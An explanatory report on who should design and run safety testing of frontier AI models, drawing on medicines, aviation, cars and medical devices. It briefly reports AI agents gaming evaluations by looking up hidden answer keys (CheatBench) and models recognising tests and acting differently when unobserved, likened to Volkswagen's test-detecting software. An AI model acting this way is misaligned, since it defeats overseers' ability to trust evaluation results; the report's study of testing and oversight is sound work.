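# Who should design, set standards for and run the testing of AI models: industry, government or independent experts

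## What jobs does testing an AI model involve, and who can do them?

Companies that build AI models test them before release, and often afterwards, to find out whether the models could cause serious harm. Governments, nonprofit groups, consultancies and university researchers also test them. The basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Most of the dispute over testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the few companies that develop them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders scrutinise AI systems less rigorously than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. It is hard to say in general whether outsiders should do more, and which ones, because testing a model involves several jobs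 that different people could do.

### Seven jobs in one test

Suppose a developer (a company that builds AI models) has trained a new model, and somebody worries it could help a person with no scientific training make a chemical weapon. Addressing that worry involves seven jobs: choosing which risk to test for, designing the method, setting the acceptable result, running the test, interpreting the result, deciding what to do, and checking the testers.

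Choosing which risk to test for excludes many others. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks of frontier AI into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security such as the theft of a model, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. A chemical-weapons test covers only one kind of misuse. If a developer has a month for testing and spends it all on chemical weapons, it will learn nothing about emotional dependence.

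The designer has to turn the worry into a test procedure. One design measures what the model knows by putting a few hundred written questions to it and having chemists grade the answers. Another measures whether a beginner can use that knowledge. It recruits novices, gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compares the plans they write. The same model could look dangerous on one design and harmless on the other. The designer also has to choose whether to test the model the public will get, which refuses many such requests, or a version without the safety training.

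Then someone has to decide how much help is too much. In October 2024 the developer Anthropic promised to delay a release if a model came close to giving "significantly helpful advice" for building a biological or chemical weapon, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. Whoever applies that standard has to judge, for example, whether the help is significant if novices score ten points higher with the model than without it. They should preferably set the threshold before the scores come in, since anyone who sets it afterwards can pick one that the model passes.

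Running the test means recruiting the novices, sending the prompts, recording the answers and repeating the runs enough times to average out chance differences. Interpreting the results is harder, because a low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it has the knowledge but refused to give it, or that the testers worded the prompts poorly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call a test's failure to detect a dangerous capability a false negative, and they expect more time and deeper access to reduce both false negatives and false alarms. Models have also become better at recognising tests. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned, in an open statement featured in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models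 in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

The next job is deciding what to do with the results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists the decisions that such tests inform at the company: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should work on. In the chemistry case, the developer might release the model, release it with a filter on chemistry questions, or hold it back. Someone should also check whether the chemists were competent, whether anyone had a stake in the result, and whether another team would have got the same number. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, concludes that independent audits will need criteria for the auditor as well as for the audit.

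One organisation can do all seven jobs, or several can share them. At the start of 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found that developers did most evaluation of proprietary and unreleased systems in-house and disclosed their methods and results selectively. Under an arrangement Scale AI announced in early 2025, in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the US government's testing institute and Scale, a commercial tester, would design evaluations together, Scale would run them, and each developer would choose whether to pass its results to the government.

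### Audits and standards

An audit checks a company's claims, practices or systems against a stated standard, and may or may not include new tests. In the chemistry case, an auditor might never query the model. It could be enough to request the developer's records and check them against its published promise to test for chemical-weapons help, confirming that the tests took place, that they used the version that went on sale, and that they produced the results the developer reported. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, the requirements come before the audit, so that the auditor knows what information to collect.

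A standard is a written, shared rule for how to measure something, what result is acceptable, or how a developer or tester must behave. Examples would be a scoring guide used by every chemistry tester, a maximum score, or a rule that testers disclose who funds them. Auditors can use standards that others wrote, and Brundage and colleagues point out that these can be the law, good industry practice or the company's own policies. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of risk. But the public may learn almost nothing from an audit against only a company's own statements if the company has claimed very little. An auditor could, for example, confirm a developer's claim that "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

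### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC sorts testing by the tester's relation to the product. The provider's own checks are first-party. Checks by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, are second-party. Checks by someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest are third-party. An outside consultant's work is still first-party if the provider controls the consultant.

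Researchers who study AI audits define the parties differently. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) call contractors second parties and reserve "third party" for people with no contractual relationship to the company. The ambiguity has caused disputes. Academics working as contractors for the firm pymetrics examined its hiring software, and pymetrics marketed the study as a third-party audit. Other researchers objected in an open letter; the firm had funded the work, and several of its employees were co-authors. Standards bodies also classify regulators differently. ISO/IEC gives consumer-protection regulators as an example of second parties, while ANSI, the American standards institute, lists regulators among third parties.

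In the debate over frontier AI, "third-party tester" usually means any person or organisation, other than the developer or its customer, that evaluates or audits a model or company. The term covers government institutes, academics with no contract and firms that the developer pays, so being called a third-party tester doesn't mean that a tester is independent.

### What the tester can see

What a tester can find depends on how much access to the model the developer gives them. Casper and colleagues borrowed from security and software testing three terms for levels of access.

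With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. If the model gives a novice usable instructions for a weapon, that is direct proof of a failure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, stresses that such results match how the system would behave in practice. A run of refusals proves much less, because there are far too many possible wordings to test and an untried one may still work. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour).

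Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the model nearly always refuses but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a dangerous answer. A tester who sees the probabilities can estimate that chance directly, while a black-box tester might need thousands of attempts to notice it. To calculate which change to a prompt would most efficiently break the refusal, the tester also needs gradients, which measure how the output shifts with small changes to the input or to the model's internal numbers.

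White-box access gives the tester the whole system, including the gradients, the weights (the numbers that training sets) and the activations (the values the model computes as it runs). The tester can now carry out that calculation, look for internal traces of the chemistry knowledge, and see what the model knows by retraining it to stop refusing. But the tester cannot learn from the weights how carefully the developer filtered chemistry papers out of the training data, or what the developer's own tests found. That takes access to the developer's records, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Examining the model's internals also cannot establish whether a novice could carry out the instructions in a real laboratory.

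Researchers define the levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues classify access to the model's written reasoning as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own examples, as grey-box, but Casper and colleagues treat it as needing something close to full access. A tester who reports "grey-box access" therefore has to list exactly what the developer provided, or readers cannot tell what the test could have missed.

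### Producing facts and judging evidence

Some outside testers produce new facts about a model, while others judge evidence the developer already holds. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, calls these "fact generation" and "evidence analysis" and complains that people constantly confuse the two.

In the chemistry case, the study of novices found that people with the model did ten points better. Producing that finding takes chemists, people who know how to get the best performance out of a model, and someone who can design an experiment. An evidence analyst starts from the developer's file, which might hold that study, the error rate of the chemistry filter and an account of who can use the unfiltered version, and judges whether all this supports the claim that the model is safe to release. This takes someone who can follow a long argument, find the step that nobody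 tested, and suspect what the company may have left out. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that the developer has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process.

Shlegeris expects that in the most dangerous period, companies will report most of the facts that matter and outsiders will generate only a small share. An analyst would then work several steps away from any measurement, and he doubts there is much to gain from putting, say, the people who try to break into a company's computers in the same organization as the people who write the overall assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing*, one of his examples of the confusion, does call for auditors to both verify and test, though it would let a lead auditor bring in specialists.

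Shlegeris seems right about the skills, but it is less clear that the organisations should be separate. An analyst who cannot rerun any part of the file has to take the company's word for it. Even METR, a nonprofit that runs its own evaluations, has had to do this. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

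### Who does the work

The main developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They hold the models and the records, and they normally decide whether to release a model. They also have large testing teams. Mint described one exercise in which a member of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team launched a thousand copies of a model with instructions to hack simulated targets.

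The British government tests frontier models, often before release, through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was later called CAISI, until 2026. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, and developers frequently gave it models whose safeguards they had reduced or removed. Six months later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as a tiny office with no permanent leader, which had stopped publishing its research and whose staff reported to the White House. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

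METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) grew out of a project that Beth Barnes founded after leaving OpenAI in 2022. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said she thought some neutral third party should be developing evaluations. Apollo Research, in Britain, is known for testing whether models scheme, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Transluce is a nonprofit AI research group whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testers. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.

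Commercial testers include Scale AI and, since September 2026, the consultancy Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Academics such as Casper at MIT devise new methods and show where existing ones fail. Standards bodies such as ISO and IEC write shared rules through committees in which national bodies take part. NIST's AI consortium contributes by preparing early "zero drafts" of testing standards for private standards bodies to develop, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

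Who should do these jobs became a political issue in 2026. In September, after several incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected, executives of six companies signed a document, unveiled by President Trump, that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. By October, when CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) appeared, California and dozens of countries wanted to make audits mandatory. Proposals differ on who should do what. Those listed in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* include independent audits of particular uses, private verification organisations that certify models, a single semi-independent testing body, a government office that approves models before release, and outside assessors stationed inside the companies.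 Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the access that companies have promised produces useful results. The Center warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

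## How do other industries divide the work between manufacturers, regulators and independent laboratories?

Most proposals for testing AI have a precedent in another industry. A government office that approves models before release would resemble a medicines regulator, and private organisations already certify medical devices in Europe. In nearly every established system, the manufacturer does or pays for much of the testing. The systems differ more in who judges the results and whether anyone outside the company looks at the product before it goes on sale.

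### Medicines

A drug company designs its own trials and pays for them. In the United States, it must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which then has 30 days to block the first trial. The company uses small early trials to check for side effects and find a workable dose. Before the large trials that test whether the drug works, it usually meets the agency to discuss which patients to enrol, what to compare the drug with and what result would count as success. It can also ask the agency to formally assess the protocol, the document that fixes these choices in advance. If the agency agrees in writing that the design could support approval, it can reverse that agreement only for a serious scientific reason that emerges later.

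The company, or a contractor it hires, then recruits hospitals and runs the trial. Where possible, neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug, which makes it hard for anyone to bias the result. Afterwards the company submits the data for each patient. FDA statisticians redo the main analyses, inspectors visit some of the hospitals and factories to check the records, and the agency decides whether the company may sell the drug.

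A medicines regulator rarely runs a trial itself. It influences trials by arguing about the method before there are any results, and through its power to refuse approval. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, liken medicines to nuclear power because in both, nobody can tell whether the finished product is safe by examining it alone, and regulators have to oversee how the company made it. They also warn that medicines regulation has suffered from capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and from contradictory national standards.

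### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the American safety rules for aircraft. When Boeing develops a new model, Boeing and the agency agree on which rules apply and how the company will show that the design meets each one, whether by calculation, simulation or test flight. Boeing's engineers do that work at Boeing's expense. Someone must then review the evidence for each rule and find that the design complies. After that, the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each aeroplane also needs an airworthiness certificate as it leaves production.

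Manufacturers' own employees do much of the reviewing. A 1958 law put the FAA's power to delegate into statute, and in the 1960s the agency began letting engineering staff at some airlines, repair stations and manufacturers approve modifications to existing aircraft, to reduce delays. The 2005 rule that created the present system, the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program*, recounts this history. Under that system, a company typically performs functions it would otherwise have to request from the agency, as the FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains. At Boeing, authorised employees paid by the company examine their colleagues' evidence and make findings on the government's behalf. AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, citing Congress's audit office, puts the manufacturers' share of certification work above 90%.

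Most aviation authorities use delegation, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. Delegation gives the regulator access to expertise that it would struggle to employ directly.

### Cars

American car makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and they don't need government safety approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and test procedures. Each manufacturer decides how much testing it needs to be confident of passing, then puts a certification label on every car. NHTSA buys some cars from dealers and pays laboratories to test them. It can order a recall if a car fails or if a safety defect is found in cars already on the road. For exhaust emissions, however, the Environmental Protection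 Agency (EPA) must issue a certificate before a car can be sold. The EPA relies mostly on the manufacturer's own test data, though it retests some models.

In Europe a national authority approves each type of car before sale, and approval in one EU country is valid in all the others. The manufacturer pays a testing organisation that the authority has designated, called a "technical service", to run the tests or watch the manufacturer run them.

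Neither system shows buyers which of two legal cars would protect a family better. Buyers can compare cars using crash ratings from bodies such as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and Euro NCAP, which governments, motoring clubs and insurers support. These bodies design their own tests, often harsher than the law requires, and publish the scores. They cannot ban a car, but a bad score embarrasses its manufacturer. In 2012 the American institute introduced a test in which only the driver's-side front corner of the car hits a barrier. Eight of the first eleven models it tested did badly, though all were legal to sell. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, in some cases mainly where the test hit them. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough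 for a top rating on the passenger's side.

### Medical devices and electrical goods

Most medical devices are sold in the EU without approval from a European agency. EU law sets general safety requirements, and standards bodies turn them into detailed technical standards. Manufacturers of simple products declare for themselves that they comply, but an implant or other higher-risk device needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company, that a national government has designated. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Its staff audit the factory's quality system and read the design file, which contains the manufacturer's test results and clinical evidence. If they are satisfied, the manufacturer may apply the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU, while national authorities monitor devices on the market for problems.

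Brundage and colleagues regard the wider CE system as a workable mix of self-declaration and outside assessment. Manufacturers must keep detailed documentation and accept legal responsibility, retailers ask to see the paperwork, insurers factor it into their prices, and authorities can order recalls or impose fines.

Private testing of electrical goods began with insurers. In 1893 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago to examine wiring at the World's Fair for fire insurers. With insurers' backing he opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL still develops standards, through panels that include manufacturers and regulators. A manufacturer submits samples and pays for the tests. If the product passes, it may carry the UL mark, and inspectors make unannounced visits to the factory to check that the goods on the production line match the samples.

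The government came in later and mostly checks the laboratories. The American workplace safety agency recognises private laboratories as competent to certify equipment, and employers must use certified products for many electrical purposes. Several laboratories compete to do the testing, and they can use standards that UL wrote. For household goods, much of the pressure to certify comes from retailers, insurers and local electrical codes. Brundage and colleagues report that the UL mark goes on 22 billion products a year, but that it has often taken a legal requirement to get every manufacturer to take part.

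The table compares who does what in each sector. Cars take three rows because safety approval and crash ratings are separate systems.

| Sector | Who writes the standard | Who designs the test | Who runs it | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (US) | Congress and the FDA | Manufacturer, with FDA comments | Manufacturer, through hospitals and contractors | Manufacturer | FDA |
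| Aircraft (US) | FAA | Manufacturer, by agreement with the FAA | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | FAA, relying on findings by the manufacturer's authorised staff |
| Cars: US safety rules | NHTSA | NHTSA | Manufacturer; contracted laboratories for spot checks | Manufacturer; government for spot checks | Manufacturer before sale; NHTSA can order a recall |
| Cars: European approval | EU and UN rule-makers | EU and UN rule-makers | Technical service, or manufacturer under its eye | Manufacturer | National approval authority |
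| Cars: crash ratings | Rating body | Rating body | Rating body | Mainly insurers, governments and motoring clubs | Buyers |
| Higher-risk medical devices (Europe) | EU and standards bodies | Manufacturer, following the standards | Manufacturer; notified body reviews the results | Manufacturer | Notified body |
| Electrical goods (US) | UL and other private standards bodies | The same bodies | Private laboratory | Manufacturer | Private laboratory |

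### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, which affected its stability in some conditions, and had added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew could not recover.

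*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But it also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Part of the problem was that the MAX was a variant of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the rules required a fresh assessment only of the changed parts and whatever those changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this worked for isolated changes but could miss how several changes interacted. MCAS also became much more forceful during development, and Boeing did not consistently update its safety analyses to match.

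Delegation made these gaps harder to notice. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the FAA had handed 87% of the certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Four of Boeing's authorised employees knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 an authorised employee went along with a decision not to describe MCAS as a new function, which Boeing feared would add cost and increase the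 certification and training burden. In 2016 another raised concerns within Boeing, but not with the FAA, about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes.

People at Boeing knew about the conflict of interest. In the company's 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

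The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight. The international team was more cautious, writing that with adequate oversight the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". On the whole, the evidence supports the team's view. The same system of delegation had helped American airlines go more than ten years with only one passenger death. Boeing had no legal duty to hand over the simulator result, so a government engineer reviewing the official file might never have seen it. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing was also short of experienced specialists, and the House committee describes senior FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour. With the same staff and managers, the FAA might not have caught the problem even if it had kept more of the work. Delegation was still responsible for part of the failure, because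 the employees who knew and kept quiet held their positions in order to represent the FAA.

When the FAA recertified the MAX in 2020, it made the findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them to Boeing, according to HSToday. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had still inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

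One small comparison also supports delegation. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months, the production quality findings were comparable whoever issued the certificates, and the FAA (2026) returned the whole task to Boeing in July. The evidence is limited because Boeing presumably knew that the FAA was watching, and because checking a finished aeroplane against an approved design takes much less judgement than deciding whether a new piece of software is safe.

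### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) obtained certification from its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, for silicone breast implants with an approved medical gel, and then filled many of them with a cheaper industrial silicone. According to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, admitted to French police that his staff had hidden the evidence from the auditors.

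The fraud came to light after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures and French government inspectors visited the factory in March 2010. In Britain alone, about 47,000 women had received the implants. A British expert group led by the National Health Service's medical director, Bruce Keogh, concluded in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence of a long-term danger from the gel itself. A court in Marseille convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and French civil courts issued conflicting rulings on its liability before the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that it had been negligent.

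The court record suggests that TÜV missed the gel more because its inspections were limited than because it was a private certifier paid a fee. TÜV looked at documents that PIP had prepared, on days that PIP knew about. The European Court held that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. A civil servant working under the same rules would probably have missed the gel too. TÜV could have done more than the law required, and its fee may have been part of the reason it didn't, but this can't be determined from the case.

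The EU kept private certifiers paid by manufacturers but changed how they inspect. Under the 2017 regulation, these certifiers, called notified bodies, must make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples. The evidence analysts whom Buck Shlegeris wants for AI would be in much the same position as TÜV if they could neither arrive unannounced nor take samples.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

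For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official laboratory emissions tests. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the software did this using steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in an American court to charges that included conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the company had systematically deceived the German approval authority.

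The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, helped expose the fraud without looking for it. It had commissioned a team at West Virginia University to find out how well American diesel cars performed in normal driving. The team fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on the road. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit, depending on the car and the route, yet both had passed on the rollers at the California regulator's laboratory. After the team published its results in 2014, Volkswagen offered the regulators technical excuses and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It confessed only when the regulators, whose further tests still showed high emissions, used a power the university team lacked and made clear that they would not approve the next year's diesel models for sale.

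Warning signs had appeared earlier in Europe. The European Parliament's inquiry committee reported in 2017 that the European Commission's research centre had measured large gaps between laboratory and road emissions years before the scandal. EU law had banned such software since 2007, but national authorities had not looked for it.

Unlike the other two cases, this one offers little evidence about who should run a test. California's government laboratory had no stake in Volkswagen's sales, but Volkswagen still deceived it because the company knew the test procedure in advance. Europe later added tests on real roads. AI testing faces a very similar problem, except that a model may come to recognise tests without anybody having programmed it to. It is also harder to say what the equivalent of a road test would be. Testers could disguise their prompts as ordinary work or study how customers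 use the model, but they can't safely wait for a real customer to try to make a chemical weapon.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received the certificate in March 2017. An AI developer may replace its product many times in such a period. Manheim and colleagues note that within about a year, ChatGPT switched to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and produce images. A standard for the original version would have missed much of what the later one could do. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if people find new ways to use it. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began to chain many calls to a language model so that it could pursue plans with several steps. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had tested for that in advance. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions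 to become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those stop being true.

A developer that updates its model every few weeks would prefer outsiders to check only what has changed, which is roughly what the FAA did with the MAX. This would probably work worse for AI, because a change to an engine mount doesn't affect most of an aeroplane, whereas further training can alter a model's behaviour in areas the developer didn't mean to change. But a full drug-style review of every update would take longer than the update stays in use. Some compromise seems unavoidable, perhaps a full assessment of each major model and automated tests for the updates in between. None of the five industries has had to run such a system at this speed.

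The measures for AI are also less settled. A crash laboratory can measure the force on a dummy's head and a cancer trial can count deaths, but nobody has a comparably accepted measure of how close a model comes to helping a novice build a weapon. Testers often don't know in advance which abilities a new model will have, and therefore what to measure. Test questions can also leak. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, where OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers without the public knowing.

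UL's engineers and Europe's notified bodies can work largely from written standards. Without a good standard, each private certifier has to improvise its own, and a government will find it hard to tell a lenient certifier from a strict one. The medicines model depends less on a finished standard, because the regulator and the company argue over what would count as evidence for each drug, but the regulator needs enough scientists to argue its side. A field can start testing before it has standards. Merrill's laboratory ran tests for about nine years before it published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903.

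The number of companies also matters. UL has so many clients that it can risk offending one. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the field is more like large aircraft manufacturing than household appliances. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) found that governments tend to do more of the auditing themselves in concentrated, high-risk industries. A government could plausibly examine every important frontier model, though it could never examine every household appliance. But when an industry has few companies, they hold much of the expertise, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that public agencies can match what those companies pay. They warn that an overseer without its own technical expertise may become a rubber stamp. The FAA's Boeing office came close to that with MCAS.

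Electrical fires were common, so the insurers who backed Merrill could count their losses and see whether testing reduced them. AI insurers mostly lack this advantage, and they have no claims to count for a catastrophe that has never happened. Brundage and colleagues note that early insurance against cyberattacks struggled until standardised security assessments supplied enough data. Insurance against everyday AI failures, such as faulty code or leaked personal information, might improve in the same way because claims will accumulate, but this is much less likely for the chemical-weapons case.

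Finally, most of the checks in these industries apply when a product goes on sale. An unsold car in a factory endangers hardly anyone, but a developer can use a powerful model inside the company long before release, and somebody may steal it in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to cover internal use as well as public products. Of the five industries, medicine comes closest to this, since a company must clear its plans with the regulator before it gives an experimental drug to the first volunteer. Recalls also differ. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within minutes, while a car maker may need years to repair a million cars. In that respect, the American practice of selling first and checking later looks more tolerable for AI. But nobody can recall a model once the developer has published its weights.

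## Who should write the evaluations?

Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests because it knew the procedure in advance. AI developers often know even more about their models' tests, because they wrote the questions, set the scoring rules and decided how much help the model gets during the test.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager et al., Oxford Martin School, January 2025) proposes how to divide this work among developers, governments and independent groups. The memo's fifteen authors include staff of the UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio. Apollo and SecureBio could plausibly receive some of the grants it recommends.

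### Four ways to write a test

A government institute can write the test alone. Its main advantage is access to classified knowledge. To test whether a model knows the hardest step in making a weapon, the test writer has to know which step is hardest, and government scientists may have learned that from work they cannot discuss. The institute also has no model to sell. But it bears the whole cost, and outside groups get no practice in writing tests.

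A government can also write the test jointly with experts it hires. In October 2025 the American institute, then still called CAISI, picked the contractor Signature Science (2025) to develop benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) for models' chemical and biological abilities, under an agreement worth up to $3 million. Joint work brings in specialists and lets officials follow the test's development. Thurnherr and colleagues expect it to be expensive too, partly because the two sides must coordinate.

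Public bodies, foundations or developers can instead give grants to academics, nonprofits and firms, and leave them to write tests on their own. Several groups can then study the same question in different ways, repeat each other's work, and try ideas that a government office would think too risky to fund. They can also ask questions that embarrass developers. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that was new in October 2026, measures how often AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts such as looking up a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for xAI's Grok. xAI would probably not have published that comparison, and few people would have trusted it if Anthropic had. The drawback is that the funder may know too little about how a test was built to judge its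 quality.

Developers can write their own tests. They know what data they trained the model on, what went wrong during training and which prompts broke earlier versions. An outsider could spend weeks looking for a weakness that the developer's staff already know about. Developers can also test a model cheaply and before its release. But they profit from favourable results, and this conflict of interest matters most when a regulator relies on those results.

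### Sorting the tests

Thurnherr and colleagues say they have nine criteria for choosing who should write an evaluation, but they list only eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the expertise is, whether the work needs secret information, how urgent the test is, and how important it is that the writer's incentives favour preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model the writer needs, what the work costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily a public body could verify that the test works.

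Choosing who should write a test takes two steps. The first rules out anyone who lacks the skills, clearance, access or money to write it. The second compares the remaining candidates on how soon they could produce a working test and whether they are independent enough, given how bad the harm would be. If a candidate has a stake in the result, the second step also considers whether a public body would notice a test that didn't work, and how long that would take.

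The memo covers a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. It doesn't discuss flattery, but its criteria are easy enough to apply to a test of whether a chatbot flatters its users, for example by praising a hopeless business plan or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects.

| Criterion | Advanced biological weapon | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
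| Subject expertise | Rare | Fairly common |
| Secret information | Possibly classified | None |
| Urgency | High if models are close to the ability | High, since people already use the product |
| Need for an author with the right incentives | Very high | Moderate |
| Access to the model | Close to white-box | Black-box |
| Cost | High | Low |
| Technical skill | High | Moderate |
| Ease of checking the test | Low outside government | High once the questions are public |
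| Best author | Government | Several independent groups, plus developers |

For weapons, the first step mostly settles the choice in favor of government institutes working with the state's own weapons experts. A developer has access to the model but usually not to the classified information. Some of its staff may hold security clearances, but private companies have difficulty running large projects with classified material. A university biologist has neither the access nor the information. The second step confirms the choice, because most of the victims would be people with no connection to the developer, and outsiders couldn't check a test whose questions they aren't allowed to see.

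This result depends more on the secrecy than on the subject. Thurnherr and colleagues also consider a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons using only public information, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. They would have several grant-funded groups write this test, and perhaps also require developers to write tests that others can verify. Independent groups can do such work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, found that novices with AI models beat novices who had only the internet, and on several benchmarks beat trained experts.

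The first step rules out hardly anyone for tests of flattery, since a university group needs only a subscription, a few thousand conversations and a way to grade them. The developer would probably be fastest, and it can see from real conversations when users seek praise. It also has a reason to make the test lenient, since people may come back more often to a chatbot that agrees with them. But if it publishes its questions and scoring, any competent research group can repeat the test within days, so the conflict of interest does less damage. The best arrangement is probably to fund several outside groups and accept developers' tests as a supplement. A government has little reason to write this test itself and some reason not to, since it would have to decide when a chatbot is too agreeable about politics.

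The memo gives its criteria no weights and says its framework isn't detailed enough to make every decision. When the group that could write an evaluation fastest is also the least independent, somebody still has to judge whether speed or independence matters more. The sorting also assumes that a capable government institute exists, but CAISSI is so small that its capability is doubtful. If a government can't hire the biologists, the first step rules it out too, leaving nobody who could write the weapons test properly.

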